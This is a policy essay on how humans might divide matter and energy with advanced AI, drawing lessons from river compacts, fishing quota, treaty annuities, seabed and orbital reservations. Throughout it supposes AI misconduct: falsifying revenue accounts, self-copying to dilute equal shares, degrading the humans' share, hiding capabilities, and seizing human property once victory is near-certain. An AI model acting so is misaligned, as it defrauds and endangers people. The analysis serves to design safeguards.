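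The upper states used percentages to divide their portion in 1948 because they didn't know how much water would be left after the deliveries downstream. Arizona, which has a small corner of the Upper Basin, gets the first 50,000 acre-feet a year. Colorado gets 51.75 percent of the rest, Utah 23 percent, Wyoming 14 percent and New Mexico 11.25 percent. If the Upper Basin has 7.5 million acre-feet to use, Colorado gets about 3.86 million. If it has only 4 million, Colorado gets about 2.04 million, and Utah, Wyoming and New Mexico lose in the same proportion.

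In 2025 negotiators for all seven states considered a similar principle for the whole river. Each year, Lake Powell, the reservoir just above the boundary between the basins, would release a set percentage of the average "natural flow" over the previous three years. Natural flow is what the river would carry without dams or diversions. At 60 percent, for example, the release would be 7.2 million acre-feet if the average were 12 million, and 5.4 million if it were 9 million.

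The states didn't agree on the percentage. They would also have needed to agree on how to measure natural flow, because no gauge can record it directly. Hydrologists have to start with the observed flow, then add back the water that people took out and the water that reservoirs stored or lost to evaporation.

The existing rules for the reservoirs date from 2007 and expire in 2026. After the states missed deadlines in November 2025 and February 2026, the federal government wrote its own plan. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026), it issued a ten-year framework and guidelines for the first two years on August 21, 2026. The framework allows Lake Powell to release 5 to 12 million acre-feet a year. KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) explains that the lower states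 face mandatory cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet, while the upper states face only a voluntary target of 200,000. The government will write new guidelines about every two years until 2036, unless the states reach their own agreement. KANW reported in August that many people expected Arizona to sue the upper states over the 1922 compact.

Percentages would have spread the shortage more evenly, but they wouldn't have supplied any more water, so a city that needs a certain amount to survive could still have run short. The humans could deal with this by asking for a small fixed amount first and a fraction of the rest. In the ore example, they might take the first 10 tons and four ninths of everything beyond that. They would get 50 tons if the deposit were as large as expected, 450 if it were ten times as large and about 28 if it were half as large. If it held only 10 tons, they would get all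 of them.

### From tonnes of fish to shares of the catch

New Zealand tried fixed amounts for fish and gave them up. When the government introduced its quota management system in 1986, it gave fishers the right to catch a fixed number of tonnes a year, based on their past catches. The policy analyst Wells explains that the government then managed the fisheries by buying and selling tonnage. If scientists found that a stock was smaller than they had thought, the government had to buy quota back.

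This became a serious problem with orange roughy, a deep-sea fish that breeds slowly and can live for more than a century. Its stocks could not support the catches the government had allowed, and buying back enough quota would have been very expensive. In 1990 New Zealand converted the tonnages into fractions of each stock's catch limit. Someone with 10 percent of the quota can now catch 100 tonnes when the limit is 1,000 and 50 tonnes when it is 500. The change shifted the risk of a bad estimate from taxpayers to quota holders.

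Māori, the country's Indigenous people, had argued that the government was handing out fisheries that belonged to them under the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840. An interim settlement in 1989 promised them 10 percent of the existing quota. The final settlement in 1992 paid for a half share in Sealord, a large fishing company. It also gave them "20% of quota for any new quota management stocks" (New Zealand Legislation, *Māori Fisheries Act 2004*, 2004). The quota system began with fewer than 30 species and now covers about 100, so this clause has applied to most of them.

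A clause like this could give the humans a share of goods that nobody has listed. In the earlier example, they got nothing from a third good worth 900 units because the agreement covered only A and B. A right to 20 percent of anything added later would give them 180 units once the good entered the system, and a right to half would give them 450.

But the New Zealand government decides whether a species enters the quota system. An AI that controlled the equivalent list of shared goods could leave a good off, or describe that good as a by-product of something the parties had already divided. The humans would be safer if every good counted as shared unless both sides had agreed to exclude it.

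### How other claims can shrink a percentage

Part of the Māori share has shrunk because the government had already promised quota to other fishers. In 1986 it asked many fishers to catch less so that fish stocks could recover. RNZ (2025) reports that these fishers could take a payment or wait and get priority for free quota when the stocks recovered. The promise to those who waited is called a 28N right, after a section of the law.

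The government could easily keep this promise while quota was a number of tonnes, because it could issue more tonnes. Once quota became shares that added up to 100 percent for each stock, one owner could gain a larger share only if others lost some of theirs. According to The Spinoff's *The Crown has been siphoning off Māori fisheries quota for decades*, when the catch limit rises in a fishery with outstanding 28N rights, the government permanently moves shares from the other quota owners to the rights holders. The owners who lose shares include iwi (Māori tribes), and they receive no compensation.

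Suppose iwi own 10 percent of a stock with a limit of 1,000 tonnes, and other fishers hold 28N rights to 500 tonnes. To protect the fish, the government cuts the limit to 500 tonnes, and the iwi catch falls from 100 tonnes to 50. The fish recover and the limit goes back to 1,000 tonnes. The 28N holders receive the entire increase, so iwi still catch 50 tonnes, which is now 5 percent of the limit. If the government had closed the fishery and later reopened it with a limit of 500 tonnes, the 28N holders would have received the whole 500 tonnes. The Spinoff confirms that iwi can lose their whole allocation in this way.

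The rule also gives iwi a reason to fear conservation measures. When the government cut several catch limits in 2017, Scoop's *Minister's Decision Erodes Māori Fisheries Settlement* quoted a Māori fisheries leader who supported catching less but objected to the method because iwi would lose shares when the limits rose again.

The losses so far are modest. Wells puts them at about $14 million over 30 years, and Te Ohu Kaimoana, the trust that protects the settlement on behalf of iwi, says they affect only some of the 10 percent promised in 1989. But iwi did nothing to cause them. They lost part of the quota they had kept because of a promise the government had made to somebody else.

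Humans could lose much more to an AI's earlier promises. Suppose the AI has already pledged 60 percent of B to other AIs. If the agreement gives the humans half of what remains, they get 20 percent of B. To keep their half, they need a term that requires each side to meet its earlier promises out of its own share.

### Annuities that were supposed to rise

With an income claim, the parties don't have to divide the resource. In 1850 William Robinson, acting for the British Crown, negotiated two treaties with the Anishinaabe north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior. The Anishinaabe gave up vast territories in return for annual payments. Law360's *SCC's 9-0 judgment on interpreting historic treaties a big win* puts the first payments at $1.70 a person under the Huron treaty and $1.60 under the Superior treaty.

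Under the treaty, the Crown was to raise the annuities if the land produced enough for the government to pay more "without incurring loss" (quoted in ABlawg, 2024). This clause seems to suit people who cannot value what they are giving up, because the Anishinaabe didn't have to guess how much the mines, forests and rivers would earn, which nobody knew in 1850. But any increase beyond $4 a person was up to the Crown, which raised the annuity to $4 in 1875 and has not raised it since.

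Treaties without such a clause have left people no better off. From 1871, Canada made further treaties with First Nations, mostly to the west, promising annuities of usually $5 a person. Several of those nations are now suing because the payments have not kept up with prices. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) says the amounts will stay the same for now.

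The Lake Superior nations sued over the Robinson annuities in 2001, and the Lake Huron nations in 2014. In July 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled unanimously in *Restoule* that the Crown had broken its promise. According to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2024), the Crown must consider from time to time whether it can afford to pay more without incurring a loss. If it can, it must decide liberally, justly and honorably whether to raise the annuity and by how much. The courts can review that decision. But the judges did not find that the treaties promised any particular sum or a fair share of the revenue.

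The Huron nations settled their claim for past payments in 2023, for $10 billion. The Supreme Court gave the federal government and Ontario six months to negotiate with the Superior nations, who asked for nearly $36 billion. The governments offered $3 billion, the talks failed, and in January 2025 the governments set the amount themselves at $3.6 billion. The Superior nations complained that the governments' negotiators had only listened and referred everything to "decision makers", as CP24's *Judge affirms $3.6B treaty settlement for First Nations in northwestern Ont* (2026) reports. In February 2026 Justice Patricia Hennessy criticized how the governments had negotiated but upheld the amount.

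### Whose accounts count

*Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), Hennessy's judgment in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, shows how hard it is to calculate a share of revenue even when everybody uses the same records. Ontario's experts first concluded that the Crown had lost $4.2 billion on the Superior lands since 1850. After cross-examination, Ontario changed this to a gain of $2.7 billion. The federal government's figure was $11.2 billion, and the Superior nations' figure at trial was $56.9 billion.

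Ontario then awarded the nations all of its $2.7 billion and added $900 million, partly to allow for taxes it had collected. The federal government awarded 27 percent of its $11.2 billion, or about $3 billion, and later added $300 million to its half. Both governments arrived at a total of exactly $3.6 billion, which Hennessy called an "unexplained coincidence". Ontario's 100 percent was worth less than the federal government's 27 percent, so the nations would have learned little about their payment from the percentage alone.

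Much of the gap between $11.2 billion and $56.9 billion comes from the interest rates used to convert old revenue into today's money, which are 5.3 percent a year for the lower figure and 7.2 percent for the higher. Over a century, a dollar grows to about $175 at the lower rate and about $1,050 at the higher one.

The parties also disagreed about costs. Ontario wanted to deduct part of what it had spent on railways and settlers' roads, because they made it cheaper to bring timber and ore to market. The Superior nations replied that this would make them pay for the settlement of their own land. The province's accounts did not separate spending in the treaty territory from spending in the rest of Ontario. Hennessy observed that until recently Ontario had not acknowledged any duty to measure or share the territory's wealth.

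Even accurate accounts can leave out some of the benefit if the stronger party changes how it collects its money. Direct revenue from mining, forestry, land and water made up 30 percent of Ontario's income in 1913 and less than 1 percent in 2020. The economy had diversified, but Ontario had also begun to tax incomes and company profits, and it now collected some of the gains from the land through those taxes. The federal government left them out of its calculation, and Hennessy accepted this because they are so hard to estimate.

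An AI would have many more ways to keep its reported income low. It could sell ore cheaply to another company it controls, or charge the mine high fees for planning that the AI does. It might also use the ore to build machines for itself instead of selling it. B would then produce no revenue, however much the AI benefited, and the humans would receive nothing from their half share.

A royalty on sales is harder to manipulate than a share of profit, because it doesn't depend on the AI's costs. In the ore example, a royalty of a quarter of the sale price pays the humans $50 whatever costs the AI reports, the same amount as half the true profit. But a royalty can stop worthwhile mining. If the ore costs $1.60 a ton to dig and sells for $2, mining makes a profit of 40 cents a ton. After the royalty, the AI keeps only $1.50 a ton, which is less than the cost of digging, so it would leave the ore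 in the ground.

Taking the royalty in ore instead of money makes cheating even harder. The humans would take every fourth truckload, and they could check their share by weighing the ore instead of auditing accounts. They would have a physical share of what comes out of the ground, although the AI would still decide when to dig.

### Income without ownership

The Anishinaabe also had little control over the land once they had exchanged it for an income. Earlier courts had held that the promise of higher annuities did not give them a trust or any other interest in the territory, and Hennessy followed those rulings. When the payments failed to rise, the Anishinaabe could not halt a mine or lease a forest to a better tenant. They could only ask the Crown to use its discretion, and then sue. The Supreme Court's decision came 23 years after the first lawsuit.

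Even then, the courts left much of the decision to the Crown. Hennessy wrote that there is no correct percentage for the nations' share. She asked whether $3.6 billion fell within a range of honorable results, rather than recalculating the compensation herself. If an AI had similar discretion over payments to humans, it could choose the lowest figure a court would tolerate.

Enforcing the promise was also expensive. The Huron nations' lawyers were due $510 million, a larger sum than 15 of the 21 nations received. According to Castanet's *Judge says $510M in fees for lawyers in treaty case was unreasonable*, a judge reduced the fee to $23 million.

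The $13.6 billion covers only past years. In May 2026 the Robinson Huron Treaty Litigation Fund's *2026 Treaty Day Payments* told members that the annuity was still $4 and that talks on future increases were still about process and data. Netmizaaggamig Nishnaabeg's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that six of the twelve Superior nations have received their share of the compensation. The other six say they never gave up their land, and the governments are holding their money until those claims are settled.

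Income still has an advantage over a physical share, because it can pay people who don't know how to use what they own. Humans might leave their half of B idle for a century, whereas half of the AI's profit from B would reach them every year. But they can get much the same benefit by leasing their half to the AI. If the rent is too low or the AI stops paying, they still own their half, whereas the Anishinaabe had nothing similar to fall back on.

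### A payment for a group or for each person

The Robinson-Superior treaty promised £500 a year to a community of 1,240 people. The payment would shrink in proportion if the population fell below two thirds of that number, but nothing in the treaty required it to rise if the population grew. The Litigation Fund says the Crown owes the Huron annuity to the nations collectively, but Canada pays it to individuals, at $4 each.

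The choice between a fixed total and a fixed amount per person matters for any group whose size may change. When members share a fixed total equally, such as a deposit or a galaxy, each new member reduces everyone else's share. A fixed amount per person instead requires the provider to supply more as the group grows.

Dividing a resource equally among all current claimants rewards them for copying themselves. Suppose ten minds each have a tenth of a resource, and one of them makes a copy of itself. There are now eleven equal shares. The mind and its copy together hold two of them, or about 18 percent, while the other nine minds drop from 10 percent each to about 9. If those nine also make one copy each, every original and its copy together hold 10 percent again, but each mind has only 5 percent.

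People can increase their numbers only slowly, because a new person takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up. Software can copy itself as fast as it can find computers to run on. If there were one AI at first and the number of AIs doubled every day, they would outnumber 8 billion humans after 33 days. After 43 days, humans would hold less than 0.1% of anything divided equally among humans and AIs.

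Inheritance law can divide an estate per head or by branch of the family. Suppose a woman leaves everything to her grandchildren, and one of her two late children had one child while the other had four. Dividing per head gives each grandchild a fifth, while dividing by branch gives the only child half and the other four an eighth each. Dividing by branch removes the reward for copying, because a mind that made a thousand copies of itself would have to divide its own share among them.

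A fixed share for humanity as a whole applies the same idea to just two branches, humans and AIs. The humans would keep their half however many AIs there were. But the agreement has to settle in advance how many groups there can be. If every kind of AI counts as a group with an equal claim, one AI could split into nine slightly different kinds and reduce the humans' share from a half to a tenth. To prevent this, any new group would need to take its share from the group that created it.

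It may also become unclear who counts as human. If people learn to run a copy of someone's brain on a computer, that copy has a plausible claim to be human. One person could then make a billion copies and take a large part of humanity's half. Counting by branch would prevent this, because the copies would divide the original person's share. But children in large families would then inherit less than only children, which many would think unfair, so humans might prefer to count born children per head and copies by branch.

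The most serious objection to group shares is moral. If 8 billion humans hold one half and a trillion AIs hold the other, each human has 125 times as much as each AI, which is hard to defend if the AIs' interests count as much as human interests do. Whoever made the copies may be to blame, since they knew what the copies would have to live on, but the copies didn't choose to exist and are just as poor either way. Requiring makers to set aside enough for each new mind before creating it would meet part of the objection without reducing the humans' half.

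### Dividing everything now or releasing it in stages

The parties don't have to divide everything at once. AI 2040 considers releasing space resources a tenth at a time. Nobody could then sell or waste what had not yet been released, and people would have a chance to correct mistakes in the division.

In the uranium example, a single division of 100 tons in 1930 let the party that could separate isotopes keep all the uranium-235. Suppose the two parties had instead divided 10 tons every five years. The informed party could have cheated in 1930 and 1935. By the third round, in 1940, physicists had published evidence that uranium-235 is the isotope that slow neutrons split, so the other party would have known what to test for. It would have received half the uranium-235 in the remaining 80 tons, or 280 kilograms, compared with 350 kilograms from an honest division of all 100 tons.

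The length of the gaps between releases matters. If the parties had divided 10 tons every year, all the uranium would have been gone by 1939. They could avoid guessing the right length by tying later releases to what people have learned instead of to fixed dates.

Releasing resources in stages is dangerous for humans if each release is divided equally per head. Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 8 billion AIs at the first of ten equal releases, and the number of AIs grows tenfold before each later release while the number of humans stays the same. Humans get half of the first release, an eleventh of the second and about a hundredth of the third. Over all ten, they receive about 6 percent of the total. They would have received 50 percent if the agreement had divided everything at the start, or if it had reserved half of each release for humans as a group.

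If later rounds were auctions or contests, the result would be similar. An AI that used its first tenth well would enter the next round richer and more capable than the humans, and could win a larger share each time.

Waiting also causes some loss, although for most resources it is small. Ore can still be mined later, but sunlight that nobody collects is lost. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so leaving most of its output unused for a thousand years would waste less than one part in 5 million of what remains. However, a person living today who expects to die within a century would lose everything that the agreement holds back, so the first release would have to be generous enough for them. That would not be difficult in space. If humans received half of a tenth of the Sun's output, each person would have more than 100 times the power that all of humanity uses now.

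People may also dislike having to renegotiate repeatedly. Becky Mitchell, Colorado's lead negotiator on the river, told Colorado Politics that renegotiating the rules every two years would be "incredibly difficult". If an AI kept improving, each round with it could be harder for the humans than the last. They would do better to fix their fraction at the start and leave only the way of measuring it open. If the two sides could not agree on a measure when a release came due, the humans would take half of every quantity that anyone had learned to measure by then.

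## Will the share still be there when its owner is able to use it?

Humans who settle their fraction of B early may still be unable to use it for decades. Meanwhile, the AI will be building on its own half, next to the humans' unused half. Governments have twice set resources aside for countries that lacked the means to use them, once on the deep seabed and once in orbit above the equator.

### Half of every mine site

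Nodules the size of potatoes cover parts of the deep ocean floor and contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In the 1970s only a few rich countries had any prospect of mining them, and poorer countries feared that the best sites would be gone before they could start. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, or UNCLOS, created the International Seabed Authority to manage the seabed outside national jurisdiction for the benefit of humanity. Under Article 8 of its third annex, anyone who applies for a mine site has to provide one for somebody else as well:

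1. The applicant proposes an area large enough and rich enough for two mining operations.
2. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hands over all its data on both, including maps, samples and the metal content of the nodules.
3. The Authority has 45 days to choose which part to reserve. It can take another 45 if it asks an independent expert whether the applicant has submitted all the required data.
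4. The applicant signs a contract for the other part.
5. The Enterprise, a mining company that would belong to the Authority, gets the first chance to use the reserved part. If it declines, a developing country can apply, or a company that such a country sponsors and effectively controls.

According to a policy brief by the International Seabed Authority (2024), a commission of independent experts checks whether the two parts are equal in value and recommends which one to keep.

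This is divide and choose, with the applicant dividing and the Authority choosing. An applicant that can't tell which part it will get has reason to make both equally good, based on everything it knows, including what it hasn't told the Authority.

An applicant that can predict which part the Authority will choose can keep the better one. Suppose both parts hold about the same amount of metal, but one is flat and easy to mine, while the other is full of cliffs, and only the applicant knows this. The flat part is worth 70 and the steep part 30. If the Authority always takes the part with slightly richer nodules, the applicant can draw the boundary so that the steep part has them, and keep the flat part. The Authority then gets 30, while a coin toss would get it 50 on average. The duty to hand over all data is supposed to prevent this, but an expert can hardly notice that a survey is missing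 if only the applicant knows it exists.

The Authority could learn little even from honest data. Its brief reports that early applicants investigated nodules at 2,004 points in their reserved areas. Those areas cover about a million square kilometers, so there was about one point for every 500 square kilometers. Samples were 10 to 15 kilometers apart in some places and up to 100 in others, and applicants used different sampling and analysis methods. The Authority concluded that the data were not good enough to classify the deposits by usual mining standards.

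For two other kinds of deposit, polymetallic sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, applicants had trouble collecting enough data to identify two sites of equal value. The Authority therefore let them choose between giving up a site and offering the Enterprise a future stake in a joint venture. By 2024, every sulphide applicant and three of the four crust applicants had offered the stake. A claim on a business thus mostly replaced the physical share where values were hardest to estimate. The applicants, who were the better-informed party, made that choice, and humans dividing resources with AI might want to make it themselves.

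The reserved parts aren't strictly physical shares, because the applicant has to equalize estimated value instead of area or tonnage. For nodules, that value is mostly in the metal. If microbes that live on the nodules later proved more valuable than the metal, nearly all of the microbes could be in one part.

### A site without the equipment to mine it

A mine site is of little use to a country without mining technology, so the 1982 treaty provided for access to both. Article 5 of the same annex required every contractor to agree to supply its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy anything as good on the open market. A developing country that took over the reserved part of a contractor's site could ask for the same. The duty was to last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

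The United States and other industrial countries objected to this duty, and the 1994 agreement that revised the seabed rules dropped it. The Enterprise and developing countries then had to get technology on the open market or through joint ventures, though the sites stayed reserved. Similarly, humans who negotiated both a share of B and a right to be taught how to use it could find that the second promise was easier for the AI to get out of.

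The 1994 agreement also weakened the reservation. If the Enterprise doesn't apply to work a reserved site within 15 years, the contractor that gave up the site may apply to work it, provided the contractor offers the Enterprise a place in a joint venture. The 15 years start when the Authority reserves the site or when the Enterprise begins to operate independently, whichever is later, so the long delay in getting the Enterprise started has protected the sites.

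### Who holds the reserved areas now

By 2024 seven contractors sponsored by Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, China and Jamaica had taken up about 502,000 square kilometers of reserved seabed. Between 60 and 70 percent of the area reserved for nodules was still available, depending on which of the Authority's figures one uses.

Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML) hold about 75,000 square kilometers each, together nearly 30 percent of what the seven have taken up. NORI's area consists of pieces that German, Russian and mostly eastern European applicants gave up. Both companies are subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*. A system meant to keep sites for poor countries has therefore given a company from a rich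 country exclusive rights to explore some of those sites.

That isn't necessarily a bad result for Nauru, which has about 12,000 people and could not run a mining fleet. If a sponsor can bargain with several companies and take the site back at the end, it has something much like a lease. But a state doesn't learn to mine by sponsoring a company, and it may have little idea what the company's data would be worth to a rival. Delegates to the Authority are still discussing measures against monopolies and what "effective control" should mean in the rules for commercial mining, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*.

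The Metals Company has since tried to bypass the Authority. The United States never joined UNCLOS, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for mining in international waters. In January 2026 the company's American subsidiary applied to mine 65,000 square kilometers of the Pacific under US law. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that parts of this area overlap with the areas that the subsidiary's Nauruan and Tongan sister companies hold through the Authority.

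The Authority's governing council asked for an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) reports that NORI and TOML then sued the Authority, and that on July 18, 2026, an international court for seabed disputes issued its first orders in a case of this kind. The court did not decide whether the companies had done anything wrong. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) reports that the court told the Authority to treat the companies fairly and give them the information they had requested about the inquiry. Two days later the council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years, according to PINA (2026). Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration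 contract* (2026) adds that the council again failed to finish the rules for commercial mining.

The American application has moved faster. On November 9, Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a decision from the responsible US agency by mid-December. Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification* specifies that this decision is about certifying the application, a step before the permit. The company expects to complete the whole process by the end of March 2027. Conservation groups are suing over the agency's certification of a separate, exploration-only application by the same subsidiary. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the agency gave the public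 no relevant documents to review.

Nobody has yet mined the reserved areas commercially, so the developing countries have lost no ore. But the reservation binds only those who accept the Authority's rules, and a company with ships and the backing of a powerful government may be able to mine there anyway. No method of dividing the sites could have fixed this weakness.

### An orbital position for every country

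A satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometers above the equator, circles the Earth once a day and so stays above the same spot. The orbit has limited room because satellites close together interfere with each other if they use the same frequencies for the same region. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio, normally protects whoever files for a position first. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of the orbit above their own territory, but other governments never accepted the claim.

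The ITU's members agreed instead to set some positions and frequencies aside. A 1977 plan for satellite television covered Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania, and one for the Americas followed in 1983. In 1988 another plan gave every country at least one position for other communications, with 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction, enough to serve its own territory. Countries did not have to show that they needed a satellite or say when they would launch one. Each received something close to a physical share that it could describe in degrees of orbit and megahertz without knowing what either would be worth.

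Most countries have never had their own geostationary satellite, so most of these allotments have gone unused. A satellite and its launch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which is hard to recover by serving one small country. This is an example of the threshold problem, because each allotment is large enough to be valuable in principle but often too small to earn back the cost of using it. Neighbors can combine their allotments, but they have to agree on who pays and who runs the satellite.

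Meanwhile, other operators could add satellites that did not interfere too much with the entries already in the plans. A proposal that would cause more interference needed the affected country's agreement, but under the rules for satellite television, a government that didn't reply within four months counted as having agreed. The notices of these proposals are highly technical, and governments with few satellite engineers and no satellite to defend could easily miss one.

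Small losses also add up if engineers judge each new satellite against the interference already there. Suppose each one reduces an unused allotment's protection by half a decibel, which is hardly noticeable. Twenty would reduce it by 10 decibels, which means ten times as much interference relative to the signal.

By 2019 some countries' television allotments were at least that far below their intended level of protection. The countries still formally owned their positions, but a satellite there might have been of little use. An ITU conference that year gave the worst affected countries a single chance to apply for replacements ahead of everyone else, and more than 40 did so. Luckily, suitable positions were still available, and the next conference, in 2023, approved many of the replacements.

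An AI could spoil the humans' half of B without entering it, through heat, dust, vibration or radio noise from its own half. The humans might not notice while they had no use for what the AI was damaging. An agreement could limit the total interference from all sources instead of judging each source separately. It could also treat silence as a refusal, which would protect owners who don't yet understand what they would be accepting.

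Starting in 1988, Tonga, which had no satellites of its own, filed for 16 orbital positions under the ITU's first-come rules, kept six after other members objected, and rented them to foreign operators. The philosopher James Schwartz would extend a similar system to mining asteroids and the Moon, giving states transferable mining rights. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, prefers the seabed model, because transferable state rights could turn resources that belong to all of humanity into national property. Both models depend on states expecting to deal with each other again, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would care about that.

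### Why a superintelligence might ignore the share

Sceptics doubt that human property would survive superintelligence. A title to land is an entry in a government database, and it protects the owner only because courts and police will act on it. The Aztecs owned a great deal of gold, and the Spanish took it because they had the power to. An AI stronger than every human government could likewise take human property, and no one would be able to enforce the owners' claims against it. Even an AI that respected the letter of the law might persuade people to sign their property away.

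People who think property could last usually assume that developers will succeed in making superintelligence obey instructions. Companies now train their models to serve users and obey the law. If similar training still works on much more capable systems, today's economy might give way to the next without anyone having the time or authority to replace ownership. Sceptics reply that rules written for a chatbot are a poor guide to a superintelligence's goals, and that today's models don't reliably follow even those rules.

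The sceptics also argue that an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. This is a good argument against expecting shares in a technology company to turn into ownership of galaxies, but a much weaker one against an equal share for everyone, which a benevolent AI might well choose itself. The share would be harder to protect from an AI that has its own plans for the humans' half.

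### How large a share the AI would tolerate

Such an AI may still prefer a settlement to a war. Suppose that it values resources in proportion to their quantity and that everything together is worth 1. The humans hold a fraction h. If the AI attacks, it gets everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, and the war costs it c in any case. Peace gives it 1 − h and war gives it p − c on average, so it has no reason to attack as long as

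h ≤ 1 − p + c.

When the AI is sure to win, p is 1 and the humans can hold a share worth no more than c, the amount the AI would lose by fighting for it. They may keep more if they can ruin part of their share before the AI gets it. If they can ruin a fraction d of their share h, winning gives the AI only 1 − dh, and the largest safe share becomes (1 − p + c)/(1 − pd). The table assumes that the AI would lose 1 percent of everything by fighting, so c is 0.01.

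| AI's chance of winning | Largest safe share if the AI would capture all of it intact | Largest safe share if humans could ruin 90% of it first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 93% |
| 90% | 11% | 58% |
| 99% | 2% | 18% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% |

The last column is probably too hopeful. People can wreck machines and power plants, but they can't do much to a galaxy or to the iron in an asteroid. An AI planning an attack would also first try to disable anything that could ruin the resources it wanted. As the AI spread into space, its losses from a war would shrink compared with what it could win, and losing everything on Earth would hardly matter if it stood to gain billions of galaxies.

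An AI with diminishing returns would settle for less. If value grows with the square root of the quantity, half of everything is worth about 71 percent as much to it as the whole, so it would keep to an equal split until its chance of winning reached about 72 percent. But this doesn't help the humans once the AI is certain to win.

The value of a small share depends on what the two sides are dividing. Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01 percent of resources would be 25 million stars per person if those resources were the reachable universe. The same fraction of the Earth's land would give each person less than two square meters, while agriculture alone now uses about a third of all land. Humans might starve while they waited for the AI to make them rich, so they would need a much larger share of the Earth than of the rest of the universe. The AI might mind giving up that share the most, since it would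 want nearby resources so that it could grow quickly.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon discusses three reasons why states might fight even when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. They may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a settlement, or they may want something they can't divide. Physical shares help with the third problem, at least for matter and energy. An AI could deal with the first problem by demonstrating its abilities, though it might prefer to hide some of them.

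The difficult part is making the AI's commitment last as it grows stronger. An AI with an even chance of winning may sincerely accept half of everything today. If its chance rises to 99 percent in ten years, the humans' share in the table falls to 2 percent, and today's agreement does not change that. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack while they still can, and an AI that foresees their attack has a reason to strike first. The humans would be safer if, before becoming strong, the AI gave up the power to take their share, for example by letting them keep control of something it could not easily replace.

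### Whether trade would protect owners

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein see humans and AIs with conflicting goals as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A side that attacks therefore gets 5 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. So both attack, although both would prefer peace to the war that results.

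Salib and Goldstein propose changing these payoffs by letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. The two sides could then make many small bargains over a long time, and a war would end this trade. If this raises the value of peace from 3 to 6, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein think that merely protecting AIs from needless harm would achieve little, because it would not open up trade, and their proposal relies on the gains from trade to keep the peace.

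The new payoffs don't rule out war. A side that expects an attack still gets 1 by attacking and 0 by waiting, so peace lasts only as long as each side trusts the other not to attack. Humans would have to respect the AI's half of B as carefully as they wanted the AI to respect theirs.

Humans also need something to sell if they are to trade with AI. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers and never has enough chips. It could build a robot to maintain its servers, but the chips running the robot would not be searching for primes. So it might pay humans to do the maintenance, perhaps with a vaccine it can design with almost no effort. This argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even a party that does everything better can gain by leaving some tasks to others. Critics point out that an AI can manufacture new workers, and that once another chip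 and robot cost less than feeding and housing a person, it has no reason to hire the person. Salib and Goldstein agree that conditions could change so that trade no longer benefits both sides.

The argument applies better to workers than to owners. If an AI needs people's skills, it loses them by killing the people. But an AI that rents the humans' half of B gives up part of its income every year, which it could keep by seizing the land, and the land would be just as fertile without its owners. Humans who plan to live on rent would therefore get little safety from trade unless the AI had something else to lose by breaking the agreement.

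Other AIs might deter an AI from taking the humans' shares. If many AIs of similar strength own property, each has a reason to support rules against theft, and an AI that robbed the humans might lose its partners' trust. But the AIs could protect one another's property and still ignore the humans' claims. European governments did something similar at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, when they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without consulting the Africans who lived there. Humans would be safer if their titles were hard to separate from everyone else's, for example because AIs had long bought, leased and borrowed against the same land. An AI that depended heavily on human titles would lose a lot by declaring them void.

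### A guard on every probe

Distance makes enforcement harder even if every government on Earth wants to protect the humans' share. Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system be required to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", so that the enforcer is present where a violation might happen. The space governance supplement to AI 2040 mentions this idea in passing. The name comes from the nightwatchman state, a government that only protects people and property.

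The nightwatchman would stay stronger than anyone else in the colony its probe founded. It would stop the colonists from seizing other people's resources, and no further probe could leave without a copy of it. Colonists could live as they liked apart from a short list of prohibitions, such as bans on endangering the universe or creating suffering on a huge scale. People in different star systems could also ask the nightwatchmen to enforce their contracts. Legitimate authorities could send out changes to the rules, but these would travel no faster than light, so they would take about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy.

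This arrangement suits owners who are absent or unable to use what they own. Even if a person's galaxy contained no humans for a billion years, the nightwatchmen in neighboring territory would still stop the neighbors from entering it. They would only need to know where the galaxy was and who owned it, not what it was good for.

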